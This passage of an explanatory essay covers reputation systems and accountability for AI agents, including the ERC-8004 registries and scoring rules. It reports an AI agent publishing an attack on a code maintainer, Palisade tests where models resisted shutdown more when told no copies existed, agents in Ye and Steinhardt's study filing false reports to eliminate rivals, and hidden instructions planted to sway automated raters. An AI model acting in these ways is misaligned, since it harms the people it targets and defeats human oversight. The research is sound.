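The agent had a stable name and a public history, so anyone could find out what it had done, but not who ran it. The operator came forward six days later, still anonymously, and described switching between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did. The text file that set the agent's personality included an instruction not to back down and an invitation to edit the file. The operator didn't know when that instruction had first appeared.

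The maintainer put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without the operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had posed as an agent. The Shamblog reports that the account later went inactive. The maintainer had asked GitHub, the site that hosts the code, to preserve the account as a public record. That record is still useful for studying such incidents, but the warning it provides is about a name the operator no longer needs.

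The maintainer contrasts this with what happened at the news site Ars Technica, which covered the story using quotes that an AI tool had made up. Readers knew whom to blame and left more than 1,300 comments. The reporter apologised and the site admitted the error, because both had reputations to protect.

### Where to attach the record

MJ Rathbun's record could have belonged to the running program, the account name, one of the models, the operator, a model's developer or, if the operator had set one up, a company. The choice affects who suffers from a bad record and what customers can learn from it.

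| Record attached to | Who bears the loss | What the record predicts | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance (one running copy) | Almost nobody, since a replacement is nearly free | What this copy will do while its instructions and memory last | Delete the copy |
| Named agent | The operator, while it wants to keep the name | Future conduct, if the configuration stays the same | Swap the configuration or drop the name |
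| Model version | The developer, and all operators who use the model | Tendencies shared by agents built on that model | Switch models, or release a new version |
| Operator | The operator | How carefully it sets up and supervises agents | Stay anonymous or use a front |
| Developer | The developer | The general quality of its models | Blame the operator's instructions |
| Legal entity | Its owners, usually up to what they invested | The conduct of whoever controls it | Empty it, close it and register another |

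To deter breaches, a record should follow whoever profits from them and can prevent them. For the kitchen agent, that is normally the operator. The developer is a poor substitute because it may have had nothing to do with the instruction to take commissions and has little to lose. If the operator pays $20 a month for the model and loses every restaurant, the developer loses only that $20 a month.

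A record should be attached to whatever causes the conduct it is meant to predict, which can be a single line in an agent's instructions. An operator may run an excellent purchasing agent and a careless bookkeeping agent, so an average across the two would mislead customers of both. A register could list every order under the operator's name, along with the agent and configuration that handled it. Restaurants could then judge the agent on its recent orders, while the operator would still be accountable for all of them.

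### Whether one copy's breach should count against the rest

Suppose one copy of the kitchen agent takes a bribe. A restaurant owner thinks the fault is equally likely to lie in the instructions all the copies share or in a false memory planted in this copy alone. With no other evidence, the owner has good reason to be wary of every copy. But suppose nine other copies have each been offered a bribe and refused it. If faulty instructions would make each copy accept half the bribes it was offered, the chance of all nine refusing would be about 0.2%, so the owner can be nearly sure that the problem is confined to one copy.

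One reason to hold an operator to account for all its copies together is that it could otherwise profit from a theft by deleting the copy responsible. Suppose it runs 20 copies with separate records, and one steals $500 in deposits. If the operator deletes that copy and the customers move to the other 19, the operator keeps the $500 and loses no trade. With a shared record, the theft would count against those 19 as well.

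A shared record can also be too harsh. If each of the 20 copies has a 1% chance per month of an accidental bad entry, the chance that at least one copy gets a bad entry in any given month is about 18%. Customers who abandoned all 20 copies over a single entry would often punish an operator for bad luck. They would do better to judge the rate of breaches across all the copies, and to give more weight to breaches the operator could have prevented.

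Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this doesn't deter Betty. If instead each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, punishing only one is useless, and Anna might even confess to protect Betty. A penalty therefore has to reach everyone who shares the goal that the breach served.

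Copies of an AI agent might resemble either pair of twins. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told they had no other copies. This suggests that some models treat a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves, although changing a sentence in a prompt is a crude test. The operator's incentive is clearer. It profits from all the copies, so it will mind a penalty only if the penalty lowers its total profit.

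### Proving what runs behind the name

To prevent operators from swapping configurations under the same name, Hu and colleagues propose binding the name to the configuration by cryptographic proof. Any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. Zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, could let an operator show that nothing had changed while keeping its instructions private.

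Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to decide how much to bind. If the binding includes memory, the kitchen agent becomes a new agent every time it notes down a delivery date, so it never builds up a record. Leaving memory out would let an agent with planted memories pass the check.

Frequent resets would also throw away useful evidence. In the earlier example, 500 clean orders raised an owner's confidence that an agent refuses bribes from 50% to about 62%. If the operator updated the model every 20 orders and each update wiped the record, confidence would never get above about 50.5%. Operators would also have a reason to put off security fixes. It would be better to keep the old entries, mark the date and kind of each change, and let customers decide how much to discount the earlier ones.

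Binding also doesn't stop an operator from abandoning a name. To prevent that, customers need to know who is behind the name. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems. As Hu and colleagues describe them, these would work like aircraft tail numbers and carry safety certificates, an incident history and the deployer's identity. Hu and colleagues object that inspectors can examine an aircraft, and its owner needs a new certificate after modifying it, whereas an operator can alter an agent silently.

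That objection is strong if the identifier is meant to predict what the agent will do, but weaker if it is meant to deter the operator. A tail number that led to MJ Rathbun's operator would have been useful even if it didn't identify the model that wrote the attack.

### Making a person or a company answer

Once customers can find the operator, they can count its other agents' conduct against it, and courts can hold it liable. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services. They expect it to work less well as agents delegate to other agents, because the human at the end of a long chain may take the blame for something they barely understood or controlled. It fails completely when there is no human to find, as with an abandoned agent that is still running or one that pays for its own computing.

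The maintainer's case is nearer the beginning of that progression. The operator chose the models, told the agent to answer comments without asking, and left it running for six days after the attack. A rule that made operators identifiable and liable would have given this operator a reason to pay more attention, whether or not they ordered the attack.

Arbel and colleagues also support operator liability, but they don't think it is enough. Some operators will be dead, abroad or unable to pay. Others will have taken reasonable care and still failed to foresee what their agents would do. They argue that when a shop's employee is violent, the law holds the employee responsible as well as the shop, because the employee is better placed to prevent the violence. They want to penalize AI agents directly by taking away the money and computing power that an agent needs for almost any goal.

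They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. An AI manager would receive a secret digital key to act in the company's name when it was founded, and could issue limited permissions to other agents. For example, one copy of the kitchen agent might be allowed to compare suppliers but not spend money, while another could buy parts for up to $100. A supplier would check each permission against a public registry in a fraction of a second.

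Any act with a valid key would legally be the company's. The company couldn't excuse itself by blaming a rogue copy, and nobody would need to work out how many agents it contained. A record attached to the company would survive changes of model, instructions and staff.

Arbel and colleagues expect such companies to develop stable goals and respond to the law, because a manager that handed its key to unreliable agents would lose the company's assets, and badly run companies would go out of business. This prediction is based largely on how human firms behave. It also has a gap. Competition removes companies that lose money, so a company whose agents took bribes without being caught would have more money than its honest rivals and would be more likely to survive.

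Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so the company's owners would normally lose only what they had invested, although courts could go further if the company had too little capital or was used to hide a fraud. They concede in a footnote that an owner might take all the assets out as dividends and close the company. If the owner could then register another one, the company would be another disposable name. Registration fees and minimum capital would discourage this, but they would have the same drawback as Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, since an amount that deters a rich cheat may be too much for a small honest operator.

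Disclosing ownership would help more. The proposal would require founders to disclose who owned an A-corp, but an agent's credential needn't reveal the owner to customers in ordinary dealings. Customers would still need a way to tell that a new company belonged to the owner of a disgraced one. Giving each owner a single certified pseudonym, as Friedman and Resnick suggested for people, could show the connection without revealing the owner's name.

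Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill on May 29, 2026 to create "Automated Companies" run by AI agents. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Arbel and colleagues welcome the rule that such a company would pay for harm its agents cause. But they point out that the bill includes no registry, digital keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim may be unable to tell which company's agent did the harm.

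Shruti Rajagopalan is more sceptical about creating new legal persons, arguing in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing agents. For two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp would have human owners but might have no human making its decisions. A simple way to meet this objection would be to name a responsible human officer for each A-corp.

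### Impossible, or only conditional

Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to agents built on language models. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a record attached only to a name is weak when someone can easily replace both the name and the agent behind it.

Friedman and Resnick prove that a good deal of cooperation survives even when anyone can easily take a new name, though newcomers bear the burden of sustaining it. With moderate turnover, the community loses about 5% of what it could have had. The proof has been cited as showing that cooperation collapses, which overstates the result. The model assumes that everyone can see a full and accurate history, which is rarely available in real markets.

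Brennan and Pettit (2004) similarly conclude in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* that people who use pseudonyms still have an incentive to be well thought of, even though they can soften the effects of a bad reputation by changing names or showing different sides of themselves to different audiences. An operator that has spent years building up an agent's name is in a comparable position, with money at stake as well as esteem.

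In replying to objections, Hu and colleagues argue that corporations can have reputations without having bodies because shareholders, executives and employees bear the consequences. An agent's operator can bear them too. They also discuss RepuNet, a reputation system for groups of language-model agents, and attribute its success to persistent identities, stable configurations and the absence of anyone trying to cheat. On that account, reputation depends on these conditions, and it is unclear how often real markets can meet them.

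Where they can't, Hu and colleagues would rather constrain agents in advance than punish them afterwards. Alongside configuration binding, they propose software that monitors each action as it happens and blocks or shuts down an agent that departs from its declared behaviour. The kitchen agent's payment system, for example, could block deposits to anyone except the supplier named on the restaurant's order. This would protect both the first customer of an unknown agent and the last customer of one about to close, neither of whom can rely on the operator's concern for its reputation.

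Such constraints work best on conduct that someone can describe beforehand and a computer can check. A supplier could still pay the $300 into an account that the software doesn't monitor, and no simple rule can determine whether an equipment inspection was thorough. Hu and colleagues add that agents may learn to evade monitoring, and that nobody has yet explored how their proposed mechanisms would work together. Restaurants would also have to trust the company that ran the monitoring, and its record would be one good reason to do so.

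## Turning reports of misconduct into a reputation score

Suppose the kitchen agent has kept one name for 500 orders, and restaurants have filed a report on each order. A new customer won't read 500 reports, so someone has to condense them into a score. The scoring method determines how much one breach hurts the agent, how long the harm lasts, and how much damage a rival can do with a false report.

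### The beta reputation rule

Many systems build on a rule that Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed in *The Beta Reputation System*. If an agent has r good reports and s bad ones, its score is

(r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

The score is the share of good reports after adding one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one. These two additions are the prior, which is what the rule assumes before any reports arrive. A new agent scores 0.5, and an agent with seven good reports and one bad one scores 0.8. Without the prior, an agent with a single good report would get a perfect score. The rule is named after the beta distribution, which shows how likely each possible rate of good conduct is, given the reports. The score is the mean of that distribution.

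An agent with 79 good reports and 19 bad ones also scores 0.8, on far more evidence. A customer therefore needs to see the number of reports as well as the score.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to reports on valuable transactions, which would make it harder to build a good score on small trades before cheating on a large one. They also give more weight to reporters who have good reputations themselves. This assumes that reliable traders also report honestly, but a supplier that always delivers on time may still lie about its competitors.

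### Memory and forgiveness

Under the basic rule, a recent change in behavior barely affects the score of an agent with a long record. If an agent with 500 good reports gets ten bad ones in a row, its score falls only from 0.998 to 0.979. ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) point out that the underlying model assumes each party has a fixed probability of behaving well. That assumption fails when an operator swaps the agent's configuration.

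Jøsang and Ismail solve this with a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of all earlier reports each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.98, the 500 good reports count as about 50, and ten bad ones lower the score from 0.98 to 0.80. The factor also lets an agent recover its reputation, as another 200 good reports bring the score back to 0.98.

A short memory also limits how high a score can go. With a factor of 0.5, even an agent with no bad reports can't score above 0.75, so it looks only moderately better than a newcomer. Customers would then have less reason to pay it the extra margin that makes honesty worthwhile.

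Scores can also give less weight to older ratings. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where AI agents rate other agents, tools and data sources. Cairn halves the weight of each rating every three days and pulls scores with little evidence behind them towards 0.5. By its formula, twenty of the worst possible ratings would lower a new agent's score to about 0.10. If nobody rated the agent for the next 15 days, its score would rise to 0.48, giving it nearly all the benefit of a new name.

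Chard and colleagues simulated agents that gave correct answers at first and then switched to wrong ones. The system caught 95% of them within the simulated period. These agents got little work until their bad ratings faded, then others tried them again and the system had to catch them again. A three-day half-life for ratings may suit a web tool that breaks and gets repaired, but is much too short for an agent that holds deposits.

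Customers who avoid an agent too early can also keep its score from becoming accurate. When the simulated agents chose partners at random, the system identified persistent liars almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00 (F1 accounts for both missed liars and false alarms, and 1 is the best possible). When the agents refused to deal with anyone below a minimum score and confidence level, F1 fell to 0.07, because the liars got too little work to generate the ratings that would have exposed them.

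Honest agents need some protection from mistaken complaints. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace where some satisfied buyers complain by mistake and the platform can't check who is right. It compares several ways of turning complaints into a lower reputation. Honest sellers kept 96% of their sales under the beta rule and 91% under a strong penalty proportional to complaints.

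Yang and colleagues' rule ignores complaints up to a set rate, about 7.5% in their setting, and honest sellers kept all their sales under it. Above that rate, the same complaints lower a top-rated seller's reputation about 4.6 times as much as a lowest-rated seller's. The penalty is larger because buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so each lie produces fewer complaints.

A calculating liar could stay just within the allowance. In the simulated market, this left consumer harm at 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.125 if mistaken complaints were four times as common. Such an allowance suits late deliveries better than stolen deposits, where one well-proven case should lower the score.

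### When competitors file the reports

A rival's false report is harder to deal with than an honest mistake, because the rival can choose whom to accuse and when. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied this problem in three simulated environments. In one, agents market products on social media and compete for users' votes. In another, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and simulated users pick the better answer. In the third, agents fish in a shared lake, and the stock collapses if they take too much.

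The norms came from real policies, such as Meta's advertising rules. Any agent could report another for a breach, and any agent the system removed earned nothing for the rest of the run. Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, and the researchers ran every setting with eight random seeds.

Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. In some runs, the researchers created the bad agents by fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing, fishing or reporting. The good agents in those runs had similar training on good advice and secure code. In other runs, the researchers instructed the bad agents to win at all costs, and sometimes added a hint or an explicit instruction to misuse the reports.

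The fine-tuned bad agents broke norms more often than the good ones in all three environments. In marketing and the chatbot contest, they also filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. Some bad agents, but no good ones, wrote in their reasoning that reports were a way to eliminate competitors. When every report led to removal, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. The same pattern appeared with a second model.

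In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that an agent that wants votes benefits when any competitor is removed, whereas a fishing agent benefits most when those who overfish are removed. If they are right, a restaurant's complaint about its own missing oven deserves more weight than a complaint from a rival purchasing agent. However, false reports didn't become more common when the researchers added competitors, so the agents may not have been calculating their advantage very closely.

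### Five ways to act on a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. The simplest, Naive, removes every agent that anyone reports.

Checked adds a verifier, a small language model that reads the accused agent's recent actions and the reporter's reason. The accused is removed only if the verifier finds a clear breach. The platform has to run the verifier on every report, and an agent that files a false report faces no penalty, so it can file another in the next round.

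Backfire uses the same verifier but removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report. This deters false reports, but it can also remove an honest agent over one mistake, whether the agent's or the verifier's.

RepVote gives each agent a score as a reporter. If the verifier has accepted v of its reports and rejected f, the score is

(2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + f)

RepVote uses the beta rule with a more generous prior of two good reports and one bad one, so a newcomer starts at 0.67. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused. When the total reaches 0.67, the verifier checks the accused, and RepVote updates the reporters' scores and resets the total to zero. A newcomer can therefore trigger a check alone, but an agent that has made many false reports needs other agents to report the accused too.

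This score measures only an agent's reliability as a reporter. An agent could report others accurately, earn a high score and still take bribes. Under RepVote, an agent is never removed for filing a false report. It is removed only if someone else reports it for a breach and the verifier agrees. The score would help a platform decide whose complaints to check, but it wouldn't help a restaurant decide which agent to trust with a deposit.

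RepVote is vulnerable to agents that mix true reports with false ones. EscRepVote, the fifth mechanism, makes each false report cost more than the one before:

(2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

The penalty factor k is normally 3. Suppose an agent has filed two valid reports and two false ones. The table compares its score under RepVote's symmetric rule, an asymmetric rule that multiplies every false report by 3, and EscRepVote's escalating rule.

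| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 4 ÷ (3 + 2 + 2) | 0.57 |
| Asymmetric | 4 ÷ (3 + 2 + 3 × 2) | 0.36 |
| Escalating | 4 ÷ (3 + 2 + 3 × (1 + 2)) | 0.29 |

Two reports from agents that score 0.57 or 0.36 are enough to trigger a check, but at 0.29 it takes three.

The gap widens as reports accumulate. An agent that files 300 reports and wants to keep its score at 0.67 or above can include 100 false ones under the symmetric rule, 42 under the asymmetric rule and 9 under the escalating rule. Ye and Steinhardt prove that if an agent keeps filing a fixed share of false reports, however small, its score under the escalating rule eventually falls to zero.

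But this also applies to honest reporters, who sometimes make mistakes. If the verifier rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports, the agent's score is about 0.54 after 200 reports and 0.20 after 1,000. The most active honest reporters would gradually lose their influence, and 15 rounds are too few to show this loss. Forgetting old mistakes would help them, but it would also let dishonest reporters recover.

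### How well the mechanisms worked

Ye and Steinhardt measured whether each mechanism removed bad agents faster than good ones. They counted an agent as bad if a stronger language model judged that it had broken a norm at least once during the run. A result of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. The three environments and four kinds of bad agent gave 12 settings.

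| Mechanism | Lowest result | Highest result | Settings in which it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 |

Backfire ranked first most often, but only against agents given a hint or an instruction to misuse the reports. Such agents file so many false reports that they soon get themselves removed. Backfire's best result, 6.83, was in the chatbot contest against agents with explicit instructions. Its worst, 0.72, was in the same contest against the fine-tuned agents and was worse than chance.

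EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its worst result was better than any other method's worst. A platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agents it will face has good reason to prefer it. EscRepVote also used less verifier computation than Checked in 8 settings, though its use ranged from 63% to 171% of Checked's.

Small differences between the mechanisms may be due to chance. In a separate test with four seeds per setting, the researchers tried penalty factors of 1, 3, 5 and 7. In one setting, the results were 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64. The researchers attribute this erratic pattern to variation between runs.

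The experiment also provides better evidence about filtering out false reports than about deterring them. Agents could see which others the system had removed, but not whether the verifier had accepted their own reports, so EscRepVote's advantage probably came from ignoring unreliable reporters. We don't yet know whether agents would report more honestly if they could see their scores fall.

Real markets would be harder in other ways. A sophisticated agent might manipulate the verifier, a possibility Ye and Steinhardt didn't test. In an open registry, agents could also return under new names or file reports from many fake identities, which the agents in their study couldn't do.

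### Why honest reports need their own reward

A verifier is useful for conduct it can observe, such as an agent's posts, but it couldn't tell whether the kitchen agent had inspected an oven carefully. Courts establish the facts in a few disputes. For everything else, a reputation score depends on what people choose to report.

If reports aren't independently checked, honest reporters have to outnumber liars for the scores to be reliable. In Chard and colleagues' simulations, agents that gave every peer the worst rating did little damage until they approached half the population, when the system began to flag nearly all the honest agents as bad.

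Agents don't automatically have an incentive to report honestly. Jurca and Faltings give several reasons in *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism* (2003). Any report gives competitors useful information. A good report also makes the reporter look slightly worse by comparison and may increase demand for a service that is already scarce. A false bad report has the opposite effects, so an agent can benefit from lying.

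Jurca and Faltings propose a side payment for reports. A broker pays for a report on an agent only if it matches the next report on the same agent. If the next reporter is honest and the agent tends to repeat its behaviour, a true report is more likely to match than a false one. Jurca and Faltings show that honesty remains the better choice as long as fewer than half of all reports are false.

The scheme fails when one customer's experience doesn't help predict the next customer's. Suppose everyone knows that the kitchen agent delivers one order in ten late, at random. A restaurant whose oven came late expects the next customer to report a punctual delivery, so it has a 10% chance of being paid if it tells the truth and a 90% chance if it lies. Jurca and Faltings prove that no payment based on later reports can solve the problem in this case.

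Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, developed a more precise method called peer prediction. It uses each report to forecast what another reporter will say, then pays the first reporter according to the forecast's accuracy.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good one satisfies 85% of buyers and a poor one satisfies 45%. A buyer who had a bad experience should think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied. If the system paid buyers for matching the next buyer's report, this buyer would do better to claim satisfaction.

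Under peer prediction, a bad report produces a forecast of 54% satisfied and 46% dissatisfied, while a good report produces 71% and 29%. One way to score a forecast is to take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. For the dissatisfied buyer, the average score is

- Honest bad report: 0.54 × ln(0.54) + 0.46 × ln(0.46) = −0.69
- False good report: 0.54 × ln(0.71) + 0.46 × ln(0.29) = −0.75

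The honest report scores higher because it leads to the more accurate forecast. The platform can add a constant to the scores so that nobody has to pay, and multiply them to increase the reward for honesty. But the difference between the honest and dishonest scores is small, so if a supplier offered the buyer $20 to lie, each point would have to be worth around $300 to outweigh the bribe. The payment for a good report would then vary by about $270 depending on what the next buyer said.

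Peer prediction makes honesty the best choice only if others are honest too. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that uninformative reporting can be just as stable and pay at least as well. For example, if everyone always reports good service under Jurca and Faltings's matching payment, every report matches and earns the payment.

Peer prediction is also harder to apply to misconduct, because it assumes that buyers experience the same underlying quality. An agent can treat a large hotel group well and cheat a small restaurant, in which case the restaurant's experience may be a poor guide to what the hotel group will report. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that sellers are harder to rate than products for this reason.

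In their later work, Jurca and Faltings propose a different incentive for sellers who decide separately how to treat each customer. The seller can first admit a failure and refund the customer. If it claims that the service was good and the customer disagrees, the bad report harms the seller and the customer pays a small fine. A customer who returns often can still benefit from reporting honestly, because the seller learns that she will report bad service despite the fine and stops trying to cheat her. This could help a restaurant chain that orders every month, but it would do little for a restaurant that fits out its kitchen once in ten years.

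### Retaliation and rating inflation

On human platforms, people often avoid giving bad ratings even when nobody pays them to lie. One reason is fear of retaliation, since a buyer who complains about a seller may get a bad rating in return. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013) studied this problem using feedback patterns from eBay and other sites and laboratory experiments. They found that reciprocity distorts ratings, and that changing how feedback flows through the system can make ratings more accurate. For example, a platform can hide both ratings until both sides have submitted them.

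Letting people withdraw bad ratings can make traders behave worse, although many markets allow it to give sellers a reason to put things right. *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) reports that the option led to more strategic feedback and less trustworthy trading in laboratory markets. People can use an offer to withdraw a bad rating as a bargaining tool, whether or not the other side deserved the rating.

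Ratings also tend to rise over time, as *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found in five online marketplaces. Some of the increase may reflect better service. But *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas and Horton, 2017), an earlier study of one marketplace, attributes at least 35–45% of the increase there to raters applying lower standards.

They explain the increase as a feedback loop. Raters don't want to harm the people they rate, so they give higher scores. Once most scores are high, a slightly lower one looks damning, which makes raters even more reluctant to give it. Raters were candid when the marketplace introduced a new form of private feedback, but their scores began to inflate once that feedback became public.

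Rating inflation makes it harder to tell careful agents from careless ones. Suppose a careful agent gets top marks on 90% of its orders and a careless one on 60%. After 20 orders, the careful agent has about six more top marks. If raters become so lenient that the shares rise to 98% and 92%, the difference falls to about one, which a customer could easily mistake for luck.

Automated raters may give low ratings more readily. Chard and colleagues used a language model to rate comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The model gave 10% of the agents an average rating below 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moltbook's popularity score, karma, didn't separate these agents from those the model rated higher. Their median karma was 117, compared with 116 for agents that averaged 0.65 or more.

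A second model's ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with the first's, although two models can share the same errors. An agent can try to influence an automated rater by hiding instructions in the text the rater reads. Cairn's rating guide gives the lowest possible score for this, and the model flagged 18 attempts on Moltbook.

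## Open registries and fake feedback

A score built from many reports is informative only if the reports come from different parties. In an open registry, anyone can join under any name, so the kitchen agent's operator could write fifty glowing reviews of its own agent from fifty accounts. When one party secretly controls many accounts like this, they are called Sybil identities.

### What ERC-8004 records

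The ERC-8004 standard keeps its records on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. According to Singh's *What is ERC-8004?* (2026), people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the standard in August 2025 so that agents from different organisations could assess each other without an intermediary platform.

The standard defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The number is a token that the owner can sell, and the agent's feedback goes with it, so the current operator may have bought the agent's clean record.

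Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* lists the contents of each feedback record in the registry: the reviewer's address, a number, one or two tags such as "quality" or "cost", and an optional link to a longer report, which can include proof of payment. Anyone can review an agent from any wallet (a blockchain account, which is free to create) except those that own or manage the agent. Reviewers can withdraw their feedback, but the record stays permanently visible.

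The Validation Registry would let an agent ask an outside party to check a piece of work, for example by redoing it with money at stake. Singh reports that it went back for rework and wasn't part of the official deployment in September 2026. The other two registries have run on Ethereum since January and now operate on more than twenty networks.

The standard has no official score. A reader can choose reviewers and tags and get a plain average of the matching ratings. Outside services have to work out which reviewers to trust.

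Earlier drafts were stricter about who could leave feedback. In the first, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis's *ERC-8004* (2025), each agent authorised a client to leave feedback when it accepted the client's task. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this rule but warned that it only partly reduced spam, since an agent could also authorise fake clients. The current version drops the rule, which makes fake reviews easier to post but also stops the kitchen agent from refusing authorisation to any restaurant that seems likely to complain. The standard is still a draft, so the rules may change again.

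### What the registries contain

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and feedback event on three blockchains from the standard's launch until May 13, 2026. The standard launched on Ethereum on January 29 and on the other two blockchains a few days later. The researchers also fetched the linked files and looked for payments made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services. The data cover 173,473 agents and 155,300 feedback records.

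| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
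| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders. One description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 of them. Even the 3% to 15% that declare a service may overstate the share of working agents, because the figures include every service listed in the files, whether or not anything responds at its address.

Much of the feedback contains little information about agents' conduct. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows an agent on Ethereum with a score of 100 for "privacy" and the comment "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments." Quicknode also shows that a different agent on Base received the same score and comment a day earlier.

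The numbers aren't comparable either. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some people rate out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 4 and an 86, both good ratings, average to 45, which looks poor. On Base, hundreds of records contain an agent's revenue in dollars instead of a rating.

A review without proof of payment may still be genuine, since a customer may not bother to attach it. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of payment x402 uses. Only 6.2% had. The rest may include customers who paid in some other way or from another wallet, but nothing on the blockchain distinguishes them from people who invented a transaction.

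Other studies describe the same pattern. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that one address wrote 645 of the 980 feedback records for the first 10,000 agents. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, reports that on Ethereum up to June 9, 95% of agents had no reviewers and agents rarely rated each other. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that found many registrations but little real use.

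The registries have kept growing. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records across 26 networks on August 3, with 79% of the feedback on Base. The public index they used lists fewer agents on Base and Ethereum than Xiong and colleagues found in May, so comparing the two totals wouldn't give a reliable growth rate. Jin, Wu and colleagues also counted feedback without checking who wrote it.

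### What it costs to move a score

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and its operator wants to raise the average to a target τ by adding perfect ratings of 100. The number it needs is

k = n × (τ − m) ÷ (100 − τ)

rounded up. With ten ratings that average 80 and a target of 90, k is 10 × 10 ÷ 10, or ten more ratings. The total rises from 800 to 1,800 over twenty ratings, which averages 90. At the median fee on Base, ten ratings cost 2.7 cents.

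The registry doesn't limit scores to 100, so one rating can have the same effect. A single score of 190 brings the total to 990 over eleven ratings, which also averages 90. Having many honest reviews doesn't protect an agent from this. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one record of about −155,000 would cut the score of the most-rated agent in their data from 99.9 to zero, despite its 1,552 reviews.

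Scoring services can ignore impossible values, but most agents have so few reviews that fake ratings within the normal range are enough to raise their scores. With scores capped at 100, the median agent among those below 90 needs only one perfect rating to reach 90.

Suppose the kitchen agent has 500 ratings that average 98 and keeps the $2,000 a court ordered it to refund. The restaurant gives it a zero, and the average falls to 97.8. The operator can restore it to 98 with 49 fake perfect scores, for about 13 cents. A bad rating that the operator can offset so cheaply does little to deter cheating. A rival could do more damage than the cheated restaurant did by spending about 12 cents on 45 fake zeros, which would pull the agent's average below 90.

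Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median or a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out extreme values. The median is the middle rating when all are sorted, so a single score of 190 or −155,000 hardly affects it. To control it, an attacker has to supply about half of all the ratings. If the kitchen agent's honest ratings were all 98, pulling its median below 90 would take about 500 fake zeros, raising the attacker's cost from 12 cents to $1.35.

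For an agent with few reviews, the median may be no safer than the mean. If all ten original ratings were exactly 80, adding ten perfect scores would bring both the median and the mean to 90. An eleventh would raise the median to 100, but the mean only to about 90.5. The median also hides rare misconduct, since an agent that robbed one customer in ten and served the rest perfectly would have a median of 100.

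The sums at stake are small so far. Xiong and colleagues could trace payments to some agents on Base, and the median agent in that group had received $0.70. That is still 259 times the median cost of the attack, and the attack wouldn't cost more if the agent began to handle $10,000 deposits.

### What shared funding can and can't prove

A new wallet needs money to pay fees before it can post a review. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to the account that first sent it money, then to the account that first funded that one, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same source. The figures of 73.5%, 59.2% and 90.6% are based on these groups.

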